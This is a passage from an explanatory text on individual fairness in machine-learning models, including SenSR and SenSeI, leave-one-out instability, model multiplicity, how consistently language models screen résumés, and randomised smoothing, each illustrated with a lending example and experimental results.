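In the savings example, the lender needs a penalty that is large for differences due to postcode and small for differences due to savings. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe this type of penalty as regularisation under similarity constraints. *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Mikhail Yurochkin, Amanda Bower and Yuekai Sun, 2019) proposed an early method, SenSR ("sensitive subspace robustness"). *SENSEI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2021) followed it with SenSeI ("sensitive set invariance").

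Both methods start from *sensitive directions*, which are changes to a person's features that should not affect the score. In the savings example, the only one is the change from south to north. A protected attribute is usually correlated with many features. For the Adult census data set, the researchers trained a simple model to predict sex from the other features and treated its weights as a sensitive direction, alongside race and sex themselves. For text, they can swap identity words, turning "Some people are gay" into "Some people are straight", and measure how this changes the numbers that represent the sentence. They then treat the main directions of change as sensitive.

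The similarity measure then leaves these directions out:

$$d(x,x')^2 = (x - x')^\top (I - P)(x - x').$$

The matrix $P$ picks out the part of the difference between two people that lies along the sensitive directions, and $I - P$ keeps the rest. Two savers are at distance 0 even if one lives in the north and the other in the south, while a saver and a non-saver are at distance 1 wherever they live.

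### Searching for the worst comparable person

SenSR trains the model in alternating steps. For each past borrower with features $x$ and result $y$, the algorithm searches for a comparable person on whom the model would make the largest error:

$$\max_{x'} \; \ell\bigl(y, h(x')\bigr) - \lambda\, d(x,x').$$

Here $h$ is the model, $\ell$ measures its error, and $\lambda$ is now the penalty per unit of distance moved, where movement along a sensitive direction doesn't count. The algorithm then adjusts the model to reduce its error on the people it found, while keeping the original results.

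With the even split of weights, a northern saver who repaid scores 0.8. The search moves this borrower to the south without penalty, which lowers the score to 0.5 and increases the error. The algorithm then trains the model on this imaginary southern saver who repaid, which shifts weight from postcode to savings. Once savings have the whole weight of 0.6, changing the postcode no longer increases the error.

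This is a form of *distributionally robust optimisation*, which trains a model to predict well on every population within a small earthmover distance of the training data. *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (2020) connects this training to a penalty on the Lipschitz constant. If the distance treats all features alike, robust training is therefore close to ordinary smoothing. Comparing it with SenSR then tests whether it helps to penalise sensitivity to some features more than others.

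Yurochkin, Bower and Sun made this comparison with a model that rates words as positive or negative. They gave it people's names, which should be neutral, and compared its average scores for names typical of white and of black Americans. The standard model had a gap of 7.01 on its raw scale. Untargeted smoothing, in the form of robust training with ordinary straight-line distance, reduced the gap to 3.88, a cut of a little under half. SenSR, the targeted version, reduced it to 0.30, a cut of about 96%. SenSR had an advantage in this test because the researchers had learned its sensitive directions from names.

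### A penalty on differences in score

SenSR looks at errors, and this makes its search one-sided. Take a southern saver who repaid and scores 0.5. A move to the north would raise the score to 0.8 and make the error smaller, so the search passes over it. SenSeI compares the two scores directly and counts the difference of 0.3 in either direction. It also separates accuracy from fairness, by minimising

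$$L(h) + \rho R(h),$$

where $L(h)$ is the average prediction error, $R(h)$ is the unfairness penalty, and $\rho$ sets how much the penalty counts.

Yurochkin and Sun explain the penalty by comparing it to a well-known experiment on hiring. Researchers answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés and assigned names at random. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names. That experiment measured the effect of one change, which the researchers had picked. SenSeI searches through all possible changes for the one that makes the most difference:

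$$R(h) = \max_{\Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_\Pi\bigl[\,|h(X) - h(X')|\,\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\Pi\bigl[d(X,X')\bigr] \le \varepsilon.$$

The pairing $\Pi$ matches each real person $X$ with an imaginary counterpart $X'$. The average distance between $X$ and $X'$ can be at most $\varepsilon$, and $R(h)$ is the largest average difference in score that any such pairing can produce.

In the savings example, let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1. Everyone can change postcode, because that moves them a distance of 0, and one person in ten can also gain or lose savings, because that moves them a distance of 1.

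| Weight on savings | Weight on postcode | Ridge penalty | SenSeI penalty $R(h)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Ridge regression favours the even split, while SenSeI favours the model that relies on savings alone. Even that model incurs a penalty of 0.06, because it scores savers and non-savers differently and some of those differences fall within the budget. If $\rho$ is large enough, the penalty also flattens the effect of savings.

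Trying every possible pairing would be hopeless, so Yurochkin and Sun replace the budget with a price $\lambda$ on distance:

$$R(h) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \Bigl\{ \lambda\varepsilon + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_{x'} \bigl(|h(X) - h(x')| - \lambda\, d(X,x')\bigr)\bigr] \Bigr\}.$$

For the savings-only model, the right value of $\lambda$ is 0.6. Changing someone's savings then adds 0.6 in score difference and 0.6 in penalty, which cancel, leaving only $\lambda\varepsilon$, which is 0.06. In each round of training, the algorithm draws a batch of people and finds each person's worst counterpart at the current $\lambda$. It raises $\lambda$ if the counterparts are more than $\varepsilon$ away on average and lowers it if they are nearer. Then it adjusts the model to reduce both prediction error and score differences.

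Because $R(h)$ is an average, some people can score very differently from someone similar even when its value is low. If $R(h)$ is at most $\delta$, then at most a fraction $\delta/\tau$ of people have a counterpart within $\varepsilon$ whose score differs from theirs by at least $\tau$. With $\delta = 0.06$ and $\tau = 0.3$, that could be one person in five, whereas the 2012 condition allowed no exceptions.

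As with the 2012 rule, fairness on the training data may not carry over to new people. Yurochkin and Sun prove an upper bound on the gap between the penalty on the training data and the penalty in the whole population. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of people in the training data, so halving it takes four times as much data.

### What the penalties cost and achieve

Yurochkin and Sun first tested SenSeI on two text tasks: detecting toxic comments and predicting which of 28 occupations a person has from an online biography. They compared it with SenSR and with a simpler method that swaps identity words at random during training and penalises the change in score. *Balanced accuracy* averages a model's accuracy over the classes, so that a common class doesn't dominate. Consistency is the share of texts that get the same label after every swap. The swaps used 50 identity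 words for the comments and changed gendered pronouns for the biographies.

| Method | Comments: balanced accuracy | Comments: consistency | Biographies: balanced accuracy | Biographies: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 80.7% | 62.1% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| Random word swaps | 79.5% | 76.3% | 84.1% | 97.4% |
| SenSR | 79.4% | 72.9% | 84.2% | 97.6% |
| SenSeI | 79.1% | 77.3% | 84.3% | 97.7% |

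For biographies, the model became more consistent without losing accuracy. Yurochkin and Sun suggest that a model that ignores gender also avoids some accidental links between gender and occupation. If so, this is a rare case in which a fairness penalty also reduces overfitting.

SenSeI did worse on the comments. It lost 1.6 points of accuracy, and more than a fifth of the comments still changed label for at least one identity word. It beat random swaps by one point, but the results for both methods varied by more than four points between runs. When developers already know which words to swap, SenSeI's more elaborate search seems to add little.

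The task in the Adult data is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The data have no words to swap, so the tests change either a person's race and sex or their marital status. The table also includes a simpler method, which deletes the sensitive directions from the features before training.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Same prediction after changing race and sex | Same prediction after changing marital status |
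|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 82.9% | 86.5% | 84.8% |
| Delete sensitive directions | 82.7% | 100% | 86.8% |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| SenSeI | 76.8% | 96.3% | 94.5% |

Deletion works perfectly for race and sex with almost no loss of accuracy, but it barely helps with marital status. SenSeI does much better on marital status but loses six points of accuracy. Some of that loss probably comes from giving up a pattern that predicts income, as with the real drop at $43,000, and a lender would have to decide whether marital status should count. SenSeI also reduced the typical gap between men's and women's true positive rates from 0.179 to 0.043, although that group disparity isn't part of its penalty.

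### Tests and successors in 2025 and 2026

Zhao and Ng reran SenSR and SenSeI on the Adult data in 2026. They counted the people whose predicted probability differed by more than half a percentage point from a weighted average for similar people. SenSR had a balanced accuracy of 76.7%, but 50% of people exceeded that tolerance. SenSeI reduced the share to 19%, with an accuracy of 71.0%. Zhao and Ng's own penalty, which pulls each prediction towards the average of its neighbours, reduced it to 18%, with an accuracy of 73.7%.

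The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods. Zhao and Ng's penalty directly reduces the quantity they measured, and they tuned its strength but ran SenSR and SenSeI with default settings. The comparison still supports the claim that SenSR, which requires only similar errors, does not remove many small differences in score.

Results also depend on the tolerance $\varepsilon$, which sets how close two people must be to count as similar. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) finds that researchers tend to refine the distance but leave the tolerance vague, which makes their evaluations inconsistent. In the savings example, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 1 lets everyone swap savings as well as postcode. All three models in the earlier table then have a SenSeI penalty of 0.6, so the penalty no longer distinguishes a model that uses savings from one that uses only the postcode.

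SenSeI limits unfairness only on average, but other researchers want guarantees. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that enforcing the condition directly on every pair is generally intractable, so most methods use an approximate penalty. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) builds a formal guarantee of individual fairness into the training of a neural network and tests the method on datasets including census, bank, credit and COMPAS data. The tests treat only certain features as sensitive, such as race and gender in the census data and age alone in the bank data, so the guarantee for the bank data does not cover differences in treatment by postcode.

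Changing only a sensitive feature can also create an unrealistic counterpart. Someone who had grown up in another district might have gone to a different school and have a different job. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (2025) therefore combines SenSR's kind of robust training with a causal model, which describes how some features influence others.

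All these methods need a similarity measure. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, learn one from questions like "is person A more like B or C?" and then train a network with SenSeI. They check the result by comparing the network's error on each person with its error on the similar person on whom it does worst. On two artificial and three real data sets, the average ratio of these errors was close to 1, and choosing similar people by the learned measure instead of the true one changed it by at most 0.6%.

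But the "true" measures in these experiments were random formulas, and a computer simulated the answers, including some mistakes. With 120 people in each artificial data set and half of all possible questions asked, the method had more than 800,000 answers to learn from. A panel of loan officers would supply far fewer, and the officers might disagree about what makes two borrowers alike.

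## Models retrained without one person's record

SenSR, SenSeI and their successors compare different people under the same trained model. A decision can also be arbitrary because it depends on who happened to be in the training data. The lender that copied the outcome of the nearest of seven past borrowers gave an applicant earning $43,000 a score of 0, because the one borrower with that income had defaulted. Without that borrower's record, the nearest matches would have been two people who repaid, and the same applicant would have scored 1.

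Regularisation should make predictions less likely to change when one person's record is removed, since it makes a model rely less on any single past case. But engineers usually use accuracy to judge whether they have fixed overfitting, and accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of arbitrariness.

### Removing one record and training again

Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, define the leave-one-out unfairness that a person $x$ experiences as

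$$\mathrm{LUF}(x) = \max_{i,k}\,\bigl|P(h_S(x)=k) - P(h_{S\setminus i}(x)=k)\bigr|,$$

where $h_S$ is the model that results from training on the data $S$, $S\setminus i$ is the same data without record $i$, and $k$ is a possible decision. It is the largest change in the chance of any decision that removing a single record can cause. The formula uses probabilities because training usually involves chance. A neural network starts from random weights and sees the data in a random order.

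Two networks trained on identical data may disagree by chance, so Black and Fredrikson started all the networks in a comparison from the same weights, fixed the random seeds and switched off random variation in the graphics processors. Removing a record then either changed the model's decision about a person or didn't, so the measure was always 0 or 1. Retraining without every record in turn would have taken too much computation, so they removed 100 randomly chosen records one at a time (50 for the face data) and counted the people for whom the decision changed at least once. Testing more records this way could only have raised the count.

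On the Adult census data, a small network predicted with 87% confidence that a self-employed 51-year-old woman with a degree earned more than $50,000. After Black and Fredrikson removed the record of a 39-year-old man with an 11th-grade education and a service job, the retrained network predicted the opposite. Removing his record changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the data.

They also trained a network to decide whether two photographs show the same person, a task police forces use such software for. The data held 13,000 photographs of 1,680 people. Removing one image changed 12% of the network's predictions, while its accuracy changed by less than 2%. In one case the network matched two clearly different people with a confidence of 0.84, but when it was trained without a third person's picture, the confidence was 0.07. This test was less tightly controlled because the program still drew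 pairs of faces at random during training, which may account for some of the 12%. Black and Fredrikson found similar instability with a smaller, fixed set of pairs.

### What the usual test for overfitting misses

The usual sign of overfitting is the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new people. The last column gives the share of people whose prediction changed after at least one removal.

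| Network | Accuracy on new people | Generalisation gap | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 75.0% | 25 points | about 7% |
| Adult | 84.2% | 3.4 points | about 10% |
| Adult, with adversarial training | 82.3% | about 0 | about 25% |
| Faces | 87.0% | 6.0 points | about 77% |

The German Credit network, which predicts whether borrowers are creditworthy, had by far the largest gap but the fewest unstable predictions. The data sets differ in many other ways, so the two Adult rows make a better comparison. Of those two networks, the one with no measurable overfitting was much less stable.

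Retraining a model without one person's record can change its decisions about individuals even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model is right about 840 of 1,000 applicants. If removing a record makes 15 correct decisions wrong and 15 wrong decisions correct, accuracy is still 84%, but 30 applicants get a different decision.

Leaving people out to test accuracy, as the lender did with the seven borrowers, has a related limitation because it measures only how well the model predicts the person left out. Black and Fredrikson construct a training rule for three people under which removing any one of them leaves the error on that person unchanged but flips the decision about someone else.

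Simpler, linear models trained on the same data, however, had far fewer unstable predictions, except on the faces, which a linear model can hardly handle. On the credit, census and medical data, predictions changed only for people whose predicted probability was within ten percentage points of 50%. The linear models were almost as accurate as the more complex ones on the credit and census data (84.0% against 84.2% on Adult). Dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random parts of a network during training, also seems to help, since a network for classifying pictures of clothes became less stable without it. So regularisation can reduce arbitrary treatment, but a lender can't assume it has done so just because the generalisation gap has closed.

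### A flat model that one record can overturn

The Lipschitz condition compares one model's predictions for different people, while leave-one-out unfairness compares predictions for the same person from models trained with and without a single record. A model that does perfectly on either measure can still do terribly on the other.

Of the lender's three models of the seven borrowers, the one that best predicted left-out borrowers ignored income and gave everyone the average score of 6/7, or 0.86. Its Lipschitz constant is zero, so no model could be smoother. But if the lender approves only scores of 0.9 or more, it refuses everybody. Without the record of the one default, the average would be 1, and the lender would approve everybody. Conversely, a law against lending to anyone who earns less than $43,000 creates an abrupt jump that doesn't depend on training data.

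Black and Fredrikson tested two methods that make a network less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. One of them, randomised smoothing, averages a finished model's answers over slightly altered copies of a person's features. It guarantees individual fairness under some similarity measures, but on most data sets it changed the share of unstable predictions by less than one percentage point. A plausible reason is that removing a record can move the boundary between yes and no a long way, and smoothing doesn't prevent this.

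*Adversarial training* acts earlier, while the model is being trained. At each step, the algorithm looks for the small change to each past case that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the altered case. The untargeted robust training that Yurochkin and his colleagues compared with SenSR uses the same idea. Adversarial training made networks less stable under retraining in nearly every test. The number of unstable predictions roughly doubled in most tests and nearly tripled on German Credit, and Black and Fredrikson put the largest increase at a factor of five. They suggest that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from each past case in every direction, which could give each case more influence. SenSR and SenSeI also search for worst-case people, so they may have the same side effect, but Black and Fredrikson didn't test them.

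Scores that change gradually and decisions that stay stable are still related in practice. In *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024) trained a language model 40 times on financial and medical records written out as sentences, changing only the random seed. For 10–11% of people in the Adult data and 17–23% in German Credit, at least two of the 40 versions disagreed. The researchers then checked whether a single version's confidence stayed high and steady for inputs close to each person's.

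On the Adult dataset, this check had a correlation of 0.96 with how often the versions disagreed about a person, compared with 0.62 for the model's confidence alone. On German Credit, it did no better than confidence. A lender can treat roughness around an applicant as a sign that another training run might produce a different decision. However, the check measures closeness in the model's internal representation, which may not match anyone's view of who is similar.

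### Memorising every borrower without any jumps

A model can also overfit completely without being rough. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with $p$ adjustable parameters, trained on $n$ past cases with $d$ features each. They prove that if the model fits noisy results more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

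$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. With 10,000 borrowers and 100 features, 10,000 parameters are generally enough to fit every result, but the Lipschitz constant must then be around 10. A model that fits every result with a constant of around 1 needs about a million parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke also show how to build the gradual version. Count each past result $y_i$ as 1 for repaying and −1 for defaulting, and let

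$$f(x) = \sum_i y_i\, g(\|x - x_i\|),$$

where $g$ falls smoothly from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1. This puts a gentle hill around each borrower who repaid and a gentle hollow around each one who defaulted. When there are many features and the borrowers are spread out evenly, they almost always lie at least 1 apart, so no hill or hollow affects the score at another's centre. The model reproduces every past result, including a default that came from a sudden illness, and its scores never jump.

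This model is smooth, but its predictions can still depend on a single record. A new applicant who closely resembles the borrower who fell ill scores nearly −1. If the lender retrains the model without that borrower's record, the hollow disappears and the applicant's score rises to nearly 0. With a cut-off at −0.5, the lender would reject the applicant if the record were included and approve them if it were not.

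The theorem gives the size a model needs to be smooth, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce a smooth model, so a large model can still be rough. It also assumes well-spread data. If two past borrowers are almost identical and only one repaid, no model of any size can fit both outcomes exactly and change gradually between them. Lending data with few features contain many such pairs. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) recovers the theorem with different constants and extends it to other settings, including models with several outputs.

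### A hundred models for one defendant

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) made larger changes to the training data than removing one record. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, they trained 100 simple models on the COMPAS data about reoffending, resampling the data for each model so that some people's records appeared more than once and others not at all. All 100 models made the same prediction for one defendant, but their predictions for another were evenly split. A court using just one of the models could not tell that the second defendant's result was close to a coin toss.

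Their measure, *self-consistency*, is the probability that two of the models agree about a person. If $B_1$ of $B$ models predict reoffending and $B_0$ do not, it equals

$$1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

With 101 models, a unanimous prediction gives a score of 1, a split of 81 to 20 gives 0.68, and a split of 51 to 50 gives about 0.5. When the researchers used random forests, which combine many decision trees, about half of the defendants scored below 0.7, meaning that for each of them at least 19 of the 101 predictions differed from the majority. Nearly a quarter of defendants scored about 0.5. Comparing group error rates wouldn't have revealed this, because the average gaps between racial groups were small.

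A standard remedy is to take a majority vote of the models. This works when a large majority agrees, but a vote of 51 to 50 could easily go the other way with another 101 models. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the system abstain when self-consistency is below a chosen level, such as 0.75. At that level, it would have abstained on almost half of the COMPAS cases. In a second version, each vote comes from an average of many models. The votes then agree more often, so the system abstains less but makes more mistakes.

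| Method on the Adult data | Error on the people it decides | Gap in true positive rates between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| One random forest, on average | 17% | 6.3 points |
| Vote, with abstention | 8% | 4.1 points |
| Vote among averaged models, with abstention | 14% | 5.8 points |

Close to 40% of the decisions the voting system withheld would have been wrong. Someone still has to decide these cases, and a loan officer or judge may be no more consistent than a model. The group gaps in the table also exclude these cases, so the whole process could be less equal than the part the model handles.

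Averaging models smooths out differences between training sets rather than differences between people. Accidental jumps in score fall in different places in different models, so averaging softens them. The averaged scores are also never steeper than those of the steepest model. But a pattern that appears in every training set remains. If the 0.3 deduction for southern postcodes came from thousands of prejudiced decisions, all 100 models would learn it, and so their average would include it.

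### Group corrections that make individuals' results less stable

Correcting a model for group fairness can make this kind of arbitrariness worse. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, trained ten models on the same data with different random seeds and applied several corrections to each. When predicting students' performance, the original models mostly agreed. After a correction towards equalised odds, they still agreed about roughly half of the students, but for 20% the prediction was comparable to a coin flip.

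In data from Brazil's college entrance exam, fairness corrections reduced the average gap in error rates between racial groups from 0.28 to 0.04 and lowered accuracy only from 67% to 66%, an excellent result by the usual standards. But two of the methods made scores for the less stable half of the students vary much more from one random seed to another. A third method gave consistent predictions for 90% of students, so this instability isn't inevitable.

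Long and colleagues explain how a fairness requirement can increase disagreement between models even though it rules some models out. Their example is a model with only one number to choose, a cut-off. Without a fairness requirement, the most accurate cut-off is 0, which has an error-rate gap of 0.15. Requiring a gap of at most 0.1 excludes that cut-off and leaves two equally accurate choices, one on each side of it. Everyone whose score lies between the two gets a yes under one and a no under the other, and neither accuracy nor group fairness gives a reason to prefer either cut-off.

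Averaging the corrected models' scores brought their variation back to its original level, with 30 models per average on the Brazilian data and 17 on a set of American school records. The group gaps stayed small. Long and colleagues also prove that averages converge as the number of models grows, but the guarantee is weak at these sizes, so the evidence for using 17 or 30 models is experimental. Their bound requires nearly 900 models per average for two separate averages to give a person scores within 0.1 of each other with 95% probability.

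Training with differential privacy raises a similar difficulty. Black and Fredrikson prove that it limits leave-one-out unfairness to about 0.1 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, but this only limits how much one person's record can change the probability of a decision. An applicant whose chance of approval is 50% with or without a stranger's record has no leave-one-out unfairness, even though the decision is random. Long and colleagues cite research in which the noise added for privacy made predictions vary more between training runs.

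### Evidence from prisons and a university

Models with similar accuracy don't always disagree this much. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They trained simple points-based models on more than 17,500 releases and found much more agreement than in the theoretical worst case. This fits the earlier experiments, where linear models were also stable. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models predicts. This can only increase the number of people whom the tool wrongly rates as low risk, which outside auditors had already found to be high.

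People who see a score may also pay little attention to it. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two equally good models for a selective American university from slightly different past data. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw the score from one of the models, chosen at random. Showing them a more favourable score made no meaningful difference, on average, to an applicant's chance of admission. The officers read whole applications, and the university used no cut-off on the score. If a lender automatically refused everyone below a cut-off, a different score could change the decision.

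### The same facts in different words

Many firms now use ready-made language models without retraining them for each task. A model's decision may still depend on how someone words an application. Any sensible similarity measure should put two versions of one person's application with the same facts at distance zero, so deciding them differently directly violates individual fairness.

Small models do badly on this test. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had six small open models score the résumés of invented candidates one at a time, and used the scores to compare the candidates in pairs. When they changed the layout or style of the résumés but kept the qualifications the same, 29–46% of the comparisons changed. The figure was 30% even for the model that was best at recognising the stronger candidate. A fifth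 of the pairs were equally qualified, and for those a tiny change in score is enough to create or break a tie.

Larger models make more consistent decisions. In *HALF* (2025), changing only the demographic cues in a résumé altered 9.1% of decisions by Claude 4 and 37% of those by a very small Llama model. These figures could reflect bias, instability or both.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups or sexes showed a reliable difference. When a model ranked four candidates, being listed first raised a candidate's rank by about a tenth of a place, an effect at least as large as any demographic effect they measured. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), most models called nearly every pair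 of résumés a tie when the instructions allowed it, but overwhelmingly chose the first one when they had to pick.

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, measured both problems in real complaints to the American consumer finance regulator. Language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, such as that of an older graduate or a poorer young person, with instructions to keep every fact. Three systems then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. The systems recommended money at rates that differed between groups by at most half a percentage point. But two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6–6.3% of the time. Some rewrites altered facts that mattered (two independent checks put the share at 3.3% and 11.7%), but the disagreements persisted among rewrites that passed both checks.

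Priest also tested smoothing. One of the three systems gives a probability for each remedy instead of a single answer, and its scores varied less between versions of a complaint. But when its cut-off was set so that the system awarded money as often as the other two, its decisions differed between versions about as often as theirs did. Rewriting each complaint in three standard styles and averaging the results reduced the variation in scores by about a fifth, but reduced disagreement about money by less than one percentage point.

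## Adding noise to the inputs and averaging the answers

Priest averaged a system's scores over three rewrites of each complaint. Randomised smoothing, one of the two methods Black and Fredrikson tested, similarly averages a model's answers over thousands of copies of an applicant's features, each with a little random noise added. If the model approves 70% of the copies, the applicant's new score is 0.7.

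Engineers first used this method to protect image classifiers against small malicious changes to a picture. In *Individual Fairness Revisited*, Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) adapted it so that the smoothed model meets the Lipschitz condition under a similarity measure chosen in advance. The method needs only the model's answers, so it works on models of any kind or size.

### Matching the noise to the similarity measure

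If $f$ is the original model and $g(t)$ is the probability density of the random change $t$, the share of copies that get answer $y$ is

$$h(x)[y] = \int \mathbb{1}[f(x+t)=y]\; g(t)\, dt,$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the model gives that copy the answer $y$ and 0 otherwise. The similarity measures are weighted distances of the form

$$D(x,x') = \Bigl(\sum_i w_i\,|x_i - x_i'|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}, \quad p \ge 1.$$

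With $p=1$, the measure multiplies the difference in each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights are 0.1 per $1,000 of income and 0.05 per year at an address, two applicants who differ by $2,000 and one year are 0.25 apart.

Yeom and Fredrikson's main theorem concerns noise with density

$$g(t) = \frac{e^{-2D(0,t)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this noise, the smoothed version of any model meets the Lipschitz condition under $D$ with a constant of 1. The proof for a yes-or-no model has four steps.

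1. Take two applicants at distance $D$. Noise can turn either of them into the same altered copy, and the model gives that copy the same answer whichever applicant it came from. Only the chance of drawing the copy differs.
2. By the triangle inequality, the copy is at most $D$ further from one applicant than from the other. The two densities therefore differ by a factor of at most $c = e^{2D}$.
3. Adding up over all the copies that the model approves, the two applicants' approval shares also differ by a factor of at most $c$. The same goes for their refusal shares.
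4. Call the approval shares $p$ and $q$, with $q$ the larger, and let $G = q - p$. Step 3 gives $G \le (c-1)p$ and $G \le (c-1)(1-q)$. Adding these gives $2G \le (c-1)(1-G)$, so $G \le (c-1)/(c+1)$. This limit equals $\tanh D$, which is never more than $D$.

The same argument works with more than two possible answers if we put those whose shares rise into one group and the rest into another.

The first three steps come from differential privacy, except that a small change to an applicant replaces the removal of a record. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the same way of obtaining guarantees for image classifiers.

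### One feature and a cut-off

Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income reaches a cut-off. Let $x$ be the applicant's income minus the cut-off, in thousands of dollars, and let the distance between two applicants be $w|x-x'|$. The matching noise has density $we^{-2w|t|}$, known as the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. A copy of someone above the cut-off gets a refusal only if the noise takes away more than $x$. The smoothed score is therefore

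$$h(x) = 1 - \tfrac12 e^{-2wx} \quad \text{for } x \ge 0, \qquad h(x) = \tfrac12 e^{2wx} \quad \text{for } x < 0.$$

With $w = 0.1$, an applicant $1,000 above the cut-off scores about 0.59 and one $1,000 below it scores about 0.41, where the original rule gave them 1 and 0. They are 0.2 apart under the measure, and their scores differ by 0.18.

| Weight per $1,000 | Average size of the noise | Score $1,000 below | Score $1,000 above | Score $10,000 above |
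|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | $5,000 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | $50,000 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

A smaller weight makes people count as more similar and requires more noise. As the weight approaches zero, everyone's score approaches one half. Yeom and Fredrikson point out that noise spread evenly over all possible inputs would give everyone the same score.

Adding noise also smooths away real patterns along with accidental ones. The overfitted lender refused applicants within $500 of $43,000 because one borrower with that income had fallen ill. After smoothing with $w = 0.1$, an applicant on $43,000 scores 0.90 and one on $44,000 scores 0.92, because few copies land in such a narrow range. Suppose instead that the lender approves people below $42,500 and refuses those above it because a housing subsidy ends there. Applicants on $42,000 and $43,000 then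 score 0.55 and 0.45, even though 80% of the first group repay and only 20% of the second. Regularisation for accuracy would tend to keep that drop, whereas the noise flattens it because the measure puts the two applicants close together.

### Why a majority vote brings the jump back

Image classifiers that use randomised smoothing normally report the most common answer. If the lender does this in the cut-off example, the majority answer is exactly the original rule, however much noise the lender adds, so an applicant one dollar above the cut-off still gets a yes and one a dollar below still gets a no. A majority vote removes the narrow pocket around $43,000, where about 90% of the copies get a yes, but it leaves the main jump unchanged.

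Yeom and Fredrikson acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold if the lender simply chooses the most common answer. The lender has to use the share itself, either as the applicant's chance in a lottery or to set something that varies by degree, such as a credit limit.

*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) considers applicants who adjust their features to get a better decision, and reaches a similar result by drawing the cut-off at random. This removes the jump, as long as no single value has a positive probability of being the cut-off. With one feature and symmetric noise, randomly shifting the cut-off has the same effect as randomly shifting the applicant's income.

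Some other kinds of noise disturb the inputs less than Laplace noise. Yeom and Fredrikson prove in a second theorem that, for yes-or-no models, Gaussian noise with variance $1/(2\pi w_i)$ on each feature gives the guarantee for weighted measures with $p=2$. With one feature, noise spread evenly over a $10,000 range also works, because moving an applicant by $1,000 replaces only a tenth of the possible noisy copies. In this table, an extra $1,000 never changes a score by more than ten percentage points.

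| Noise | $1,000 above | $5,000 above | $10,000 above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Gaussian | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Even over $5,000 either side | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three rules treat applicants near the cut-off almost identically, but Laplace noise does more damage to clear cases. Yeom and Fredrikson prove that, for Laplace noise, no smaller measure of the $p=1$ type would be valid for every model, and they take this as a sign that they add no more noise than necessary. But the proof holds the noise fixed, so it doesn't rule out another kind of noise that gives the same guarantee and does less harm. In their experiments, Gaussian noise did better even under $p=1$ measures, which they attribute to the Laplace distribution's heavier tails.

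### Reading a similarity measure off a model

The method so far assumes that somebody has supplied a measure. Yeom and Fredrikson also start from a model and find a measure under which it is fair. They think people may find it easier to judge a proposed measure than to write one.

One such measure always exists. Every model is individually fair if the distance between two people is simply the distance between the model's outputs for them:

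$$D(x,x') = D_Y\bigl(h(x),h(x')\bigr).$$

This is the *minimal* measure, meaning that no smaller one would work. It only restates what the model does, however, so Yeom and Fredrikson look for the smallest measure of the weighted type. For a linear model with weights $\beta_i$, that measure is

$$D(x,x') = \sum_i |\beta_i|\,|x_i - x'_i|.$$

Two people's scores can differ by at most this sum. They differ by exactly this much when every difference between the people pushes the score the same way, so none of the weights can be smaller.

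In the earlier example, ridge regression gave savings and a northern postcode weights of 0.3 each. The minimal measure for that model therefore puts a saver and a non-saver from the same district 0.3 apart, and does the same to two savers from different districts. A reviewer who thinks postcode is irrelevant can immediately see that the two savers shouldn't be separated, but we can't determine mathematically whether a measure is just.

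### Tests on four data sets

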